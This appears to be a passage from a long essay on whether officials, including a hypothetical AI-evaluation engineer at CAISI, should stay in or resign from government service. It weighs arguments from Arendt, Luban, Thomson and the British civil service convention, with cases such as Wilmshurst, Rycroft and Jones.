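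An official may not have to wait for a new president. Mythos led the administration to turn back to CAISI within a single term. Secreto had predicted that the administration would need its technical staff, which was also a reason for them to stay.

This justifies staying only if the change comes before her superiors dismiss her or move her to unrelated work. Her skills also have to be scarce, because if an equally good tester had taken her place, the government would have been just as well prepared for Mythos without her. And she has to be able to help with the new policy. The government soon stopped CAISI from publishing, so the change would have been much less useful to an official who had stayed to inform the public about AI risks than to one who had stayed to inform the government.

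### Conditions for staying

Hardly any of these writers recommended staying unconditionally. Douthat thought the duty to serve would become a duty to resign if Trump turned to open authoritarianism. Hathaway warned people not to accept a job if their resignation already looked imminent.

People who argued for staying wanted officials to decide in advance what they would refuse to do. Laura Rosenberger, in advice that Clark quotes, told career staff to write down their red lines and remind themselves of them daily. The lines discussed in 2016 mostly concerned crimes or abuses of rights, such as torture or attacks on the families of terrorists. Most disagreements about AI policy are over lawful choices, so an AI official would need different kinds of lines. An engineer might decide to refuse to sign an evaluation she believes is false, or to refuse to hide from other agencies a finding that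 a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

As a new national security lawyer, Hennessey was advised to write a resignation letter on her first day and keep it in a desk drawer, and she passed that advice on. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, recommended a signed but undated letter. Five days later, after dealing with Trump's transition team, he withdrew his advice to serve. Having a letter ready makes it a little easier for an official to resign and reminds her that she can, but it does not bind her. In June 2020, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote a resignation letter accusing Trump of doing the country "great and irreparable harm" but never sent it, according to Carnegie Council's *General Milley's Ethical Dilemma* (2022).

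Wittes and Hathaway thought resigning over a specific order would have more force than leaving early, which the public could dismiss as partisanship. Hathaway added that in classified work, a resignation might be the only sign outsiders get that something is badly wrong. This point has become more relevant to AI since the June 2026 order called for classified cyber testing.

Kohn advised candidates for political posts to find out how far they would have to defend the administration in public. Cohen changed his mind partly because he expected appointees to end up making excuses for inexcusable things. Someone who speaks for a policy lends it a reputation she earned elsewhere, so an AI safety researcher who tells the press that weakened tests are adequate may do more harm than one who helps to write them.

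For Wittes, much depended on the kind of post. Career officials had signed up to serve the country under whichever president it elected, but he called accepting a political appointment "an act of affiliation" with this one. In the November article he concluded that most decent people should refuse political posts under Trump, and set three tests for exceptions:

- The candidate should have enough independent standing to push back effectively. He thought that James Mattis and Mitt Romney might.
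- The job should not involve carrying out Trump's illegal or repugnant promises, unless the candidate had first secured a commitment that it would not. He saw little problem with the Department of Agriculture.
- The candidate should be ready to resign publicly within three months.

Hennessey disagreed about political posts because political appointees hold the power. If only enthusiasts accept these posts, careful career staff will take orders from people who do not share their caution. Wittes replied, in effect, that very few appointees would be able to use that power well. Someone offered the directorship of CAISI could ask for a promise that the centre would be free to test models and publish its findings. But Wittes warned that nobody could count on what Trump or his people said, so he wanted appointees to be ready to leave any day.

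Some officials cannot meet that condition. One of Wittes's readers told him that people in the debate assumed everyone could afford to resign, but that she could not without a lot of financial planning. He answered in the December article that most federal jobs would have nothing to do with any abuses, and that officials were responsible only for what they did themselves. If a task troubled them, they could ask to be excused from it or object in writing. AI engineers can usually afford to leave, so a promise to resign over a red line is more believable from them than from most civil servants.

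### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and saw colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War stay in their jobs as it grew. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) blamed part of their silence on the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset in Washington was her effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections. To preserve it, she gave way on the present issue so that people would listen to her on a later one, when she had the same reason to give way again. She could always justify staying by the few bad things she might still prevent, because resigning would have ended whatever influence she had left.

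Those who did object often became harmless. Colleagues encouraged George Ball, the undersecretary of state, to act as the resident devil's advocate, and invited him to speak from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. Thomson admitted he had enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

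The White House also used its doubters to calm the public, because they were good at talking to other doubters. One of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

In the formula above, saving objections for later lowers a, and reassuring critics raises h. If the engineer keeps only one test instead of four, and judges that reassuring critics does as much harm as losing two tests, staying is worth 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, even if her successor would be careless. She may not notice, because she is still relying on the estimate she made when she decided to stay.

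In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) found it puzzling that Americans, whose country was founded by people who had left other places, were so reluctant to resign from public office in protest. Thomson's explanation was that American officials, unlike British ministers, had no seat in parliament to go back to. Hirschman's remarks about immigrants suggest another explanation. He argued that people who have gone through great hardship to enter a country put off admitting any doubts about it. An official who spent years earning a security clearance and a place in policy meetings may do the same. Her silence also weakens her position in the game described earlier, where a government ignores objections from anyone it expects to stay. Each time she gives way, the government has more reason to expect her to stay.

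Defenders of staying can point to Thomson's concession that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept quiet or left before he did in 1966, though nobody can know. Thomson shows convincingly how officials talked themselves into silence, but his account is much weaker evidence that they would have achieved more by resigning.

Hathaway answered instead that the people most troubled about serving would be the most alert to its dangers. She knew that officials tell themselves comforting stories about the damage they are limiting, and that lawyers can come to believe arguments they first made only because it was their job. Thomson's account gives some reason to doubt that troubled officials are more alert, since the colleague he described as "a brilliant and humane doubter" spent his days on public relations.

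Red lines are of limited help, because the trap consists of concessions too small to cross one. Barno and Bensahel suggested that officials decide at the start how often they will reconsider whether to stay. That works better if the official also writes down what she expects to have achieved by each review. The engineer might write down two tests she means to save by June, and leave if she has saved neither. She could still postpone the deadline, but she would be aware of doing so.

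The trap is also more dangerous for advisers, such as Thomson and Ball, than for engineers who test models. An adviser who loses access has little left to offer, but an engineer produces results whether or not the White House likes her, so she has less reason to hold back objections. The halt in publication changed this for CAISI's staff, who then had to choose, much as Thomson's colleagues had, between objecting and keeping quiet so that they could go on testing.

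## The case for leaving

Thomson thought his colleagues were wrong to keep quiet. On a stricter view, they were wrong to stay, however much they objected. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (2023), who had fled Germany in 1933, made probably the best-known argument for that view in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. She wrote the essay in 1964, after the dispute over her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Opponents of serving under Trump took up her argument in 2016.

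### Obedience as support

After the war, German officials commonly said that they had stayed at their posts to prevent something worse, and that people who withdrew had shirked their responsibilities and thought only of their own souls. Others said that they had simply obeyed. Arendt replied that adults do not obey governments as children obey parents. Unlike a child, who is helpless if she refuses to cooperate, officials can leave their leader helpless by refusing, because nobody can carry out a policy alone. An official who does as she is told is therefore supporting the government. Arendt had already written in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* that "in politics obedience and support are the same", and she wanted people to ask such officials why they had supported their government.

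On this view, private disapproval makes no difference, and an official can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have done the job. Arendt accepted that this is usually true, since a bureaucracy has to be able to replace anyone. But a court tries a person rather than a system, and it can ask him why he became a cog in it or remained one.

People who choose the lesser evil, she wrote, "forget very quickly that they chose evil", and governments can exploit this. The Nazis introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and at each stage people cooperated, arguing that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

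Something similar can happen with much smaller wrongs. Suppose the CAISI engineer saves four tests out of ten this year. Next year her superiors propose to drop all four, and she saves two. The year after, she saves one of the two. Each time she has done better than the alternative she faced, so a is always above zero in the formula for the value of staying, but over the three years she has helped to remove nine of the ten tests.

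Arendt conceded that staying might have made political sense for people who meant to overthrow Hitler early on. But the people who used this argument were usually civil servants whose expert knowledge the regime needed to survive, and seldom conspirators.

### The warnings of 2016

David Luban, who teaches law and philosophy at Georgetown, wrote *The Case Against Serving* for Just Security within a week of Trump's election. Members of Trump's team had approached two of his conservative friends about jobs, and neither knew what to do. Luban's answer depended on what kind of government it turned out to be. In what he called the nightmare scenario, the president would use the state against his political opponents. Luban argued that nobody should then join the administration and that officials already inside should leave, because "the beast will tame you" even if you think you can tame it.

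He applied this even to staff who had no part in any abuse. They also kept the government running, and because they had no influence over the harmful decisions, they could not claim to be making those decisions less harmful. He thought they should leave if they could realistically do so without ruining themselves. Wittes held nearly the opposite view, that officials were responsible only for what they did themselves.

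Luban found the argument for serving "compelling" as long as the nightmare did not happen. Even then, officials should refuse to take part in what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls rotten compromises, which involve assaults on human dignity such as torture. An official could refuse such a task without resigning.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote, in a column that Clark quotes, that agreeing to serve would be a "legitimizing act" for the administration. This concern applies more to a well-known appointee than to a tester the public has never heard of.

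Eliot Cohen withdrew his advice that conservatives serve under Donald Trump because of the people they would have worked for. He explained why in a column of 15 November 2016, reprinted in Newsday as *I told conservatives to work for Donald Trump*. A friend close to the transition team had asked him to suggest candidates who had not signed the open letters against Trump, and Cohen agreed. He was astonished by the emails that followed, in which his friend was furious even with opponents of Trump who were willing to help the new administration find good people. Cohen also thought that Trump was choosing advisers mainly for their loyalty. He wrote that one bad boss was bearable, but several would "poison all decision-making".

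A quarrel with one friend, soon patched up, is weak evidence about an administration that had not yet taken office. But Cohen's conclusion was also limited to conservatives who might take political posts, and applied only "at least for now". He was content for civil servants, diplomats and retired officers to fill the jobs in the meantime. After Trump's first week as president, he said in NPR's *Former State Dept. Adviser Paints Gloomy Picture of Trump's First Week* that people who joined the White House to influence it were usually deluding themselves, and that it would influence them instead. He made an exception for those working under James Mattis at the Defense Department, and repeated it to Carnegie Council. His advice therefore depended a good deal on who the boss would be. A CAISI employee who followed it in 2026 would have had to reconsider each time the director changed.

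### Three harms of staying

These warnings combine three harms that can occur separately. An official can contribute to a wrong, lose her own sense that it is wrong, or make it look normal to other people.

Officials can cause the first harm without bad intentions. Luban's 2021 article uses "desk perpetrators", his translation of a German word, for officials who set wrongdoing in motion by drafting and signing papers. He contrasts them with "desk mitigators", who do the same paperwork to make a policy less bad. The same person can be both. An official who drafts a cruel law and manages to narrow it has helped produce the law and spared some of its victims, and in Luban's view neither fact cancels the other.

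The second harm develops slowly. As Luban described it in the Just Security essay, the official finds the work absorbing and her colleagues decent, and assumes that decent people would not do anything indecent. Her views and theirs gradually converge. She can also reassure herself by comparing herself with the true believers down the hall. She wins a few arguments, which encourages her, and accepts the defeats because she had a fair hearing. Eventually she may defend in public a decision she opposed. Luban's official no longer holds her original views, whereas the colleagues in Thomson's trap still held theirs but kept putting off voicing them.

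By 2021 Luban was less sure that serving a bad government had to erode an official's principles. He had studied two lawyers who served in Nazi Germany, Bernhard Lösener and Helmuth James von Moltke, and concluded that neither man's principles had eroded. He suspected that they had stayed firm by continuing to object. Someone who speaks up has to rehearse her reasons and would be embarrassed to abandon them later. The two cases show that officials can keep their judgment under very bad governments, but Luban acknowledges that the men were unrepresentative, so their cases are weak evidence of how many officials do.

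The third harm arises because people who are unsure whether something is wrong look to see whether anyone else is alarmed. If everyone is carrying on as usual, they do the same, and each person's calm reassures the others. Luban calls this "complicity by consorting", a term from a 2013 book on complicity by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. They count consorting as complicity only when it helps bring about the wrong, for instance because the wrongdoer takes the company of respectable people as approval.

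A recruit who joined CAISI in the autumn of 2026 would have found experienced colleagues writing evaluations that the public could not read. If none of them mentioned it, she might have assumed that testing offices always worked that way. A colleague who complained about it at meetings would have shown her otherwise. Inside an office, then, silence probably does more than staying to make such secrecy seem normal. But outsiders cannot hear the objections and see only that respected experts still work there.

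### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin also give a way of judging how much blame an accomplice deserves. In the passage that Luban quotes, they say it depends on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is (B);
- how responsible the accomplice is for her part in it, which depends on how freely and knowingly she acted (R);
- how much her act contributed, or might have contributed, to the wrong (C);
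- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose (S).

An official's contribution to a wrong is judged partly by how close her act was to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether she helped plan it.

The first three factors have to work together. If the main act is harmless, or the accomplice is not responsible for what she did, or she contributed nothing, she is not complicit at all. Shared purpose is different, because someone who hates a policy can still be complicit in it. A simple rule with these properties is

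blame = B × R × C × (1 + S)

where each factor runs from 0 to 1. The rule is only an illustration, as are the numbers that follow.

Suppose that testers find that a new AI model gives a novice substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. Their superiors suppress the report because it would embarrass the company and the administration. They also plan to leave the virus out of the one-page summary they will send other agencies. An official who edits the office's reports persuades them to include one sentence, which she writes herself, saying that the model "may in some circumstances assist users with relevant expertise".

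Hiding such a finding from the people who could act on it is a serious wrong, so B might be 0.6. She knows what the testers found, and nobody is threatening her with anything worse than losing her job, so R is 0.9. Her superiors had decided to suppress the report before they consulted her, and the full version is still in the files, but her careful sentence makes a misleading summary more believable, so C might be 0.3. She wants the finding to get out, although she is a little relieved that the office will avoid a fight over its budget, so S is 0.1.

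| Person | B | R | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official who softens the wording | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| A colleague who writes the same sentence because he wants to bury the finding | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| A tester who learns of the summary and says nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| The official, if she refuses to write anything | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

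Much depends on B. If her superiors were withholding the report only because it would help an attacker, B might be close to zero and there would be little to blame anyone for. C is harder to settle. She could say that her contribution to the wrong was negative because she improved the summary. By Luban's reasoning about the narrowed law, she did improve it, but she also wrote a misleading sentence.

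The scores don't count any good she does. Refusing brings her blame to zero, but the other agencies then learn nothing about the virus. If she writes the sentence, someone at another agency may wonder what it means and ask for the full report. Lepora and Goodin accept that an accomplice can be doing the right thing overall, but they would insist that she still bears some blame for it.

Christopher Kutz, another philosopher of complicity whom Luban discusses, holds the stricter view that anyone who intentionally takes part in a shared wrong is accountable for it, whether or not her part made a difference. On his view, the CAISI engineer should count h in full even if her successor would have been just as careful. But he allows that people who wanted the project to go differently may deserve a different response.

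### Dirty hands and many hands

Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on political action and dirty hands is the usual starting point for the idea that an act can be right on balance and still wrong the people it harms. In one of his examples, a leader orders the torture of a prisoner to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order but would still be guilty of a serious wrong. He thought a good leader would know this and feel guilty, and that the public should want such leaders.

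Bernard Williams called what is left over in such cases a moral remainder. The official who softened the report might owe the testers an explanation for blunting their finding. She should probably also keep the original wording where an inspector could find it, and correct the record once she is free to. These obligations don't determine whether she should resign, but they do mean that having a good reason to stay does not make her innocent. Leaving may also have a remainder if she promised the testers to protect their work.

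Walzer's leader knows that the decision was his, but in a large office, officials can each do a small part of something that none of them would have decided to do alone. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. One person writes the summary of the virus finding, a lawyer approves it, a deputy director signs it and the press office decides not to mention it. Each can truthfully say that the report would have stayed hidden even without their help. Thompson argued that officials should be judged individually by what they did and knew. He thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top or to blame the whole organisation equally.

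Arendt had reached a similar conclusion. She called bureaucracy "the rule of nobody", and thought that Germans who declared the whole nation guilty had unintentionally protected the people who had actually done something, because "where all are guilty, no one is".

### Clean hands at other people's expense

An official who leaves avoids complicity, but other people may suffer as a result. If the editor of the virus summary resigns, she can no longer mislead anyone, but the people at risk from the model are no safer. Hennessey made this objection in 2016, in a passage that Clark quotes, arguing that staying home "to satisfy ideals of personal integrity" would not make the world safer. Arendt knew the objection well. In her words, its supporters accused her of "germ-proof moralism".

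She understood the Germans who refused to take part as having asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards, and did not claim that they had expected to improve the world. Some chose to die rather than take part in murder. She noted that religious thinkers had rejected lesser evils more firmly than most philosophers. She had been told that the Talmud forbids a community to surrender one man for the security of the rest.

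She answered the charge of irresponsibility by arguing that people can be responsible for the world only if they have some power over it, so someone with no power has a valid excuse for withdrawing. She thought it took honesty to admit to being powerless. She added that refusal could itself be powerful, since no government could function if enough people withheld their support.

According to this answer, a single official may leave because she can achieve nothing alone, while a whole department should leave because its members could achieve a great deal together. Most real cases fall between these two. Luban's final objection was that very few people will leave, so an official cannot assume that many others will leave with her.

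Luban began his study inclined to agree with Arendt and ended it thinking that she "got it quite wrong". He concluded that staying can be right for officials who keep resisting and have room to act, which he thinks requires allies or at least silent sympathisers. He still agreed with her that officials who have neither should leave, because if they cannot reduce the harm, they are only taking part in it.

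The CAISI engineer cannot use powerlessness as an excuse while she can still save four tests, though a colleague whose findings go into a file that nobody reads might be able to. Collective refusal is also more realistic in a small office than in the German civil service. A dozen resignations could leave the government unable to test advanced models, but this would give the staff leverage only if the government wanted them back.

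### What the work does for the system

Bilsky and Davidson (2021), in *Response*, object that Luban asks mostly what one official did and whom she saved, and think he should also ask what her work did for the government as a whole. Authoritarian governments use law partly to appear rational and restrained, so a lawyer who makes a measure milder may also make the government more acceptable. Luban considered this effect mainly on colleagues and acquaintances. Bilsky and Davidson also consider its effect on the general public, business leaders, foreign investors and other governments.

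They ask, for example, whether the narrower version of a Nazi race law prevented a revolt that a broader version would have provoked, but offer no evidence that such a revolt was likely. They also accept that there is no simple way to estimate these effects in advance, which is a problem for an official who has to decide now. If she counts every possible gain in the government's reputation as a harm, she can find a reason to leave almost any job.

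Bilsky and Davidson also give a reason to stay. Even authoritarian rulers have to allow courts some independence, because obvious sham courts would not make their government look lawful. Lawyers can use that independence to protect people and challenge the regime. Bilsky and Davidson conclude that the choice is especially hard for lawyers, who can do both unusual good and unusual harm. They think a lawyer should also ask whether she could protect more people, and lend the government less legitimacy, by working outside it.

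Testers of AI models may be in a similar position to these lawyers. Companies can tell customers that the government has tested a model, and ministers can point to a testing centre when someone asks what they are doing about the risks. They can do this even if the tests are weak, and outsiders have been unable to check CAISI's tests since it stopped publishing. A centre that nobody trusted would be useless for this purpose, so the government has some reason to leave its staff a degree of independence. An engineer could use that independence to insist that every evaluation list the dangers her team did not test for.

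### From murderous regimes to a neglected risk

Arendt said that most of her argument applied to totalitarian governments, where anyone who took part in public life was implicated in the regime's crimes. Luban, too, denies that Hitler and today's demagogues are morally equivalent, and compares only the choice that officials face. Newland (2021), a former Justice Department lawyer, takes the same position in her reply to him.

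Luban also reasons that if officials could do good even under Hitler, Arendt must be wrong about milder governments, where officials usually have more room to act. He admits that this does not always follow, and knows of a tax lawyer in the Reagan administration who lost her job immediately after objecting that a policy was illegal.

A government needs much less from its staff to neglect AI risk than to persecute people. Persecution takes clerks, lawyers, drivers and guards, and it stops if enough of them quit. But if every tester had left CAISI in 2025, the government would have neglected the risk even more. An engineer who runs four tests where she used to run ten does less good than before, but the four tests are not a "lesser evil". Arendt's argument fits better when the government wants something that only experts can supply, such as a signature on a false evaluation or a public assurance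 that weak tests are adequate. By refusing, the engineer would withhold support that her superiors need.

Informed people also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. An official who expects it to kill millions may set B near 1, while her superiors may sincerely think the danger is remote. They could be badly wrong without being murderers, and she is not an accomplice to murder for continuing to work for them. Their sincerity excuses them less once they hide results that would show they are wrong, as with the virus report.

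Some government work on AI can cause harm directly rather than through neglect. An official might, for example, have to help adapt a model to identify the president's critics. Luban's 2016 advice would then apply almost unchanged, because such work is close to his nightmare scenario.

Of the risks of staying, the wearing down of judgment probably applies most directly to AI officials, because it takes only interesting work, likeable colleagues and time. An official could check herself for it by writing down, in her first month, what she thinks an adequate set of tests would include. If her list is much shorter two years later, she should be able to say which new evidence persuaded her to drop each item.

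## The case for serving any lawful government, and the British convention

The writers who argue for staying and those who argue for leaving both let the official judge whether her government's policy is bad enough to resist. Many civil servants, especially in Britain, think this gives her too much power. Voters choose a government and can remove it if they dislike the results, but they have no such control over the CAISI engineer. So she should tell her superiors everything relevant, give them her honest advice, and then carry out whatever lawful policy they choose. If she can't bring herself to do that, she should resign without campaigning against the policy.

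It therefore matters how she saves her four tests. She has done her job well if she persuades her superiors to keep them. But if she hides them in wording that nobody senior will read, or misses deadlines until her superiors lose interest, she has overruled the people entitled to decide. In 2016, Hathaway hoped that the inertia of a huge civil service would check Trump, which is more or less what defenders of this position object to.

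The same rule can protect work on AI safety. Suppose some of the engineer's colleagues thought the danger from Mythos was exaggerated and stalled the cyber testing that Trump ordered in June 2026. She would probably complain that they had no right to override the president's judgment. They could have made the same complaint a year earlier if she had stalled the guidance. She may be right about the danger, but an exception for officials who are right would not work, because everyone who obstructs thinks they are right.

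In the United States, the strongest supporters of this view start from Article II of the Constitution, which vests the executive power in the president. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a 1988 dissent that this meant all of the executive power. James Sherk, who helped design Schedule F in Trump's first term, has argued that voters lose control of their government when career staff can frustrate the president they elected. Under the January 2025 order that revived Schedule F, staff in the affected posts need not support the president personally, but their agencies can dismiss them if they do not faithfully carry out his policies.

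Wittes and others accept the duty to serve any elected president but do not want more officials dismissed. American scholars of public administration call this ideal of service "neutral competence". Many see job security as part of it, because officials who can lose their posts for giving unwelcome advice may stop giving it.

The argument is more complicated in the United States because voters also elect Congress, which gives agencies duties and money by law. If a statute requires an agency to publish something and the president tells it not to, officials cannot obey both. British ministers usually lead the majority in the House of Commons, so their officials face this conflict less often.

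### How Britain wrote the convention down

Sir William Armstrong, then head of the Home Civil Service, saw something of a paradox in the British system, because officials serve the state permanently and also serve whichever administration is in power. In *Permanent Civil Servants and temporary politicians*, Armstrong (1970) argued that this could work only under certain conditions, the first being that each administration should see itself as elected to look after the whole community.

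The best-known statement of the convention is the Armstrong memorandum, a note of guidance that the cabinet secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong (no relation to Sir William), issued in response to a trial in early 1985. Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official, was prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act for leaking documents about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War. Civil Service World's *From the editor* recounts that the judge told the jury that the public interest "is what the government of the day says it is", but the jury acquitted Ponting.

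In the note, which Hansard (1985) printed in full, Armstrong wrote that the civil service had "no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from the duly elected Government of the day". Officials owed their minister all the relevant information they had, and honest advice whether the minister liked it or not. They broke this duty if they held information back, or delayed a decision simply because they disagreed with it. Once the minister had decided, they had to carry out the decision "with precisely the same energy and good will" as if they agreed.

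Armstrong made a narrow exception for conscience. An official could consider refusing a task only if it went directly against a deeply held conviction on a fundamental issue, not merely because she would have weighed competing aims differently. She should then consult a superior, and in the last resort the head of her department, who could consult the head of the Home Civil Service. If nobody found a solution she could accept, she had to carry out the instruction or resign. Even after resigning, she had to keep the government's confidences.

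Most disputes over AI policy would fail this test, because weighing faster development against more careful testing is the kind of judgment that Armstrong left to ministers. An official who expected a policy to kill a great many people could more plausibly call it a matter of conscience.

In 1990, a minister told the MP Tam Dalyell, to whom Ponting had sent the documents, that the civil service unions had reservations about how Armstrong's account described officials' position (Hansard, 1990). A 1996 revision, *The Armstrong Memorandum* (Civil Service, 1996), let officials appeal to the independent Civil Service Commissioners instead of the head of the service. It also changed the "duly elected" government to the "duly constituted" one. The new wording is more accurate, since a British prime minister can take office between elections, but it also makes the duty depend more on lawful appointment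 than on a vote.

The main rules are now in *The Civil Service code* (UK government, 2015), which forms part of each official's contract. Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials must not frustrate it by declining to act. They also must not mislead ministers, Parliament or anyone else. An official who thinks an instruction conflicts with the Code can go to her line manager or a nominated adviser, and then to the Civil Service Commission. If that does not resolve the matter and she still cannot carry out the instruction, she must resign.

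A British counterpart of the official who edited the virus summary could have stayed in her post and refused to write the misleading sentence, because the Code requires honesty as well as obedience. But she could not normally have given the full report to a journalist, and the Commission could not have helped her if her only complaint was that a lawful and honestly presented policy was unwise.

### One ministerial direction, step by step

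Senior British officials have a further option when the dispute involves money. Every department has an accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary (the top official), who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The UK government's *Public spending* (2021) lists four standards a proposal must meet: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. Regularity means roughly that the spending is within the department's legal powers and Treasury rules. If the accounting officer thinks a proposal fails any of them, she can ask the minister for a written direction, which makes the minister accountable for the decision.

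The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 ministerial directions in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade.

In April 2022 the home secretary, Priti Patel, wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would process their claims. Her permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, took advice on the plan and wrote to her on 13 April (Rycroft, 2022, *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)*). He was satisfied that the plan was regular, proper and feasible. But it would be good value only if it deterred people from entering the country illegally, and he did not believe anyone could find enough evidence that it would. He therefore required her written instruction to proceed. He said it was "entirely appropriate" for her to make that judgment and that he would follow it.

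Patel replied the same day. In *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)* (2022), she accepted that nobody could model the deterrent effect accurately at the start. But the asylum system was costing more than £1.5 billion a year, and she thought it would be imprudent to let the lack of a model delay a policy she believed would save lives. She formally directed Rycroft to go ahead at once.

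Rycroft then had to copy the papers to the Treasury and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending for Parliament and would inform the Public Accounts Committee. The government published both letters on 16 April, two days after it published the plan. In *What the Home Secretary's Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies*, the legal commentator David Allen Green (2022) pointed out that the direction meant the department's most senior official was worried enough to want Patel to take responsibility for the decision, but did not mean the plan was wrong, unworkable or unlawful.

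The warning did not slow the policy. The department paid Rwanda £140 million that same month, according to the Home Office (2024). By June 2024 it had spent £715 million on the scheme and a related migration law, and only four people had gone to Rwanda, all of them volunteers. These figures do not quite prove Rycroft right about deterrence, because the courts prevented the removals that were supposed to deter people. The Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, although Rycroft's letter had raised no legal objection.

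The direction also did not keep Parliament well informed. Rycroft treated it as covering all the later payments too. In December 2023, two committee chairs who had just learned of another £100 million protested in *UK-Rwanda Migration and Economic Development Partnership* (House of Commons, 2023) that Parliament lacked information about the spending.

American officials might still want a similar procedure. When the White House told CAISI's staff to stop publishing evaluations in June 2026, nobody had to sign a public letter giving reasons. A British accounting officer might not have obtained such a letter either, since withholding a report costs nothing, though she could perhaps have argued that evaluations were poor value for money if hardly anyone could read them.

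### Three officials who left

Elizabeth Wilmshurst had worked at the Foreign Office since 1974 and was one of its deputy legal advisers when she resigned on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion of Iraq. She and the other Foreign Office lawyers dealing with the matter thought the war would be unlawful without a second United Nations Security Council resolution. They had understood that the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, agreed. But on 7 March he advised that there was a reasonable case for acting without one, and on 17 March he told Parliament that the war was lawful.

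In her resignation minute, published as *Wilmshurst Resignation Letter* (2005), Wilmshurst wrote that unlawful force on such a scale "amounts to the crime of aggression", and that she could not in conscience go along with advice that it was legitimate. She later gave the Iraq Inquiry (2010) a more practical reason too, which was that her job would have required her to support the government's position at international meetings. Her superior, Sir Michael Wood, shared her view of the law but remained legal adviser until 2006. An inquiry member suggested that she must disagree with Wood about an official's duty to implement a decision once the attorney general had made it. She replied "Not at all", and said that it was an official's job to implement the decision but that she had the right to leave if she did not want to.

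Her resignation did not stop the war, and her minute stayed private for almost two years. In February 2005 the Guardian printed extracts, and the Foreign Office then released the rest under a new freedom of information law, except for two sentences. Channel 4 News obtained those sentences, which showed that Goldsmith had changed his position. Bindman writes in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that publication of the full minute increased the pressure on the government to release Goldsmith's advice, which it did that April. Wilmshurst's quiet departure eventually helped inform the public, but too late to affect the invasion, and only because someone leaked her minute.

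Sir Jonathan Jones resigned as the government's most senior legal official on 8 September 2020. Ministers were about to introduce an Internal Market Bill with clauses that overrode parts of the Brexit agreement they had signed with the EU, and one minister admitted that this would break international law "in a limited and specific way". Jones told Civil Service World, in *'The damage is done'*, that he had tried to prevent the clauses. He had also made it fairly clear to ministers and the cabinet secretary that he would have to resign if they went ahead. His department announced his resignation without comment, and he publicly explained his reasons only after working three months' notice.

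On 8 December, the day after Jones's notice ended, the government said it would drop the clauses. His resignation probably had less effect than the timing suggests, because the announcement followed talks with the European Commission. Jones welcomed the change but thought Britain's reputation had already been damaged. The government later introduced another bill to override the same part of the agreement, as the Institute for Government's *The Northern Ireland Protocol Bill* describes.

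Sir Philip Rutnam, Rycroft's predecessor at the Home Office, broke with custom altogether. In a televised statement on 29 February 2020, he said he had been the target of a "vicious and orchestrated" press campaign and that he did not believe Patel's denial of involvement. He also said he had received allegations that she shouted and swore at staff, and he announced that he would sue. His union said he could have gone quietly with compensation (Schofield, 2020, *Home Office perm sec resigns over Priti Patel row*).

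Rutnam objected to how Patel treated officials, not to her policies, so his case offers little guidance for an official who opposes a policy. It does show what a public resignation can achieve. That November, an inquiry found that Patel had bullied officials, including Rutnam, according to City A.M.'s *UK government reaches six-figure payout settlement with ex-civil servant*. The government settled before his case reached a tribunal, at a total cost of more than £370,000 (Dunton, 2021, *Home Office’s settlement with ex-perm sec topped £370k*), and Patel kept her job.

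### "An honourable course"

When Wilmshurst's minute became public in 2005, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called her resignation "an honourable course" that accorded with the Code (Hansard, *Iraq*, 2005). Twenty years later, Foreign Office managers used the same phrase with staff who had not offered to resign.

On 16 May 2025 more than 300 officials wrote to the foreign secretary, David Lammy, about Israel's conduct in Gaza. They questioned Britain's continued arms sales and feared that Britain might be complicit in breaches of international law. It was at least the fourth such letter since late 2023, according to the BBC's *Foreign Office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree over Gaza*. The Foreign Office's two most senior officials, Sir Oliver Robbins and Nick Dyer, replied on 29 May, describing a "challenge board" and listening sessions set up for staff. Their other options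 included advising through line managers, seeing a staff counsellor and reporting breaches of the Code (Brown, 2025, *Foreign Office Bosses Have a Suggestion for Staff With Gaza Conscience*). They wrote that the "ultimate recourse" for anyone whose disagreement was profound was to resign.

Robbins and Dyer's reply to the staff who had objected stated the convention accurately. It described a bargain in which officials deliver the government's policies wholeheartedly, within the law and the Code. UnHerd agreed that staff unwilling to do so should leave. Amnesty International UK objected that the reply sent a "chilling message" to officials with legitimate concerns about human rights. The reply reads rather like an invitation to leave, because it listed resignation among the remedies for people who had just objected.

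The reply also assumed that the internal channels worked. Mark Smith, who had helped to assess whether arms sales were lawful, resigned from the Foreign Office in August 2024 and told the BBC that he had used every procedure and been "completely ignored". The following month the government suspended about 30 of some 350 arms export licences, citing a clear risk of serious violations. If Smith's advice did not reach ministers, other people's advice or outside pressure probably did.

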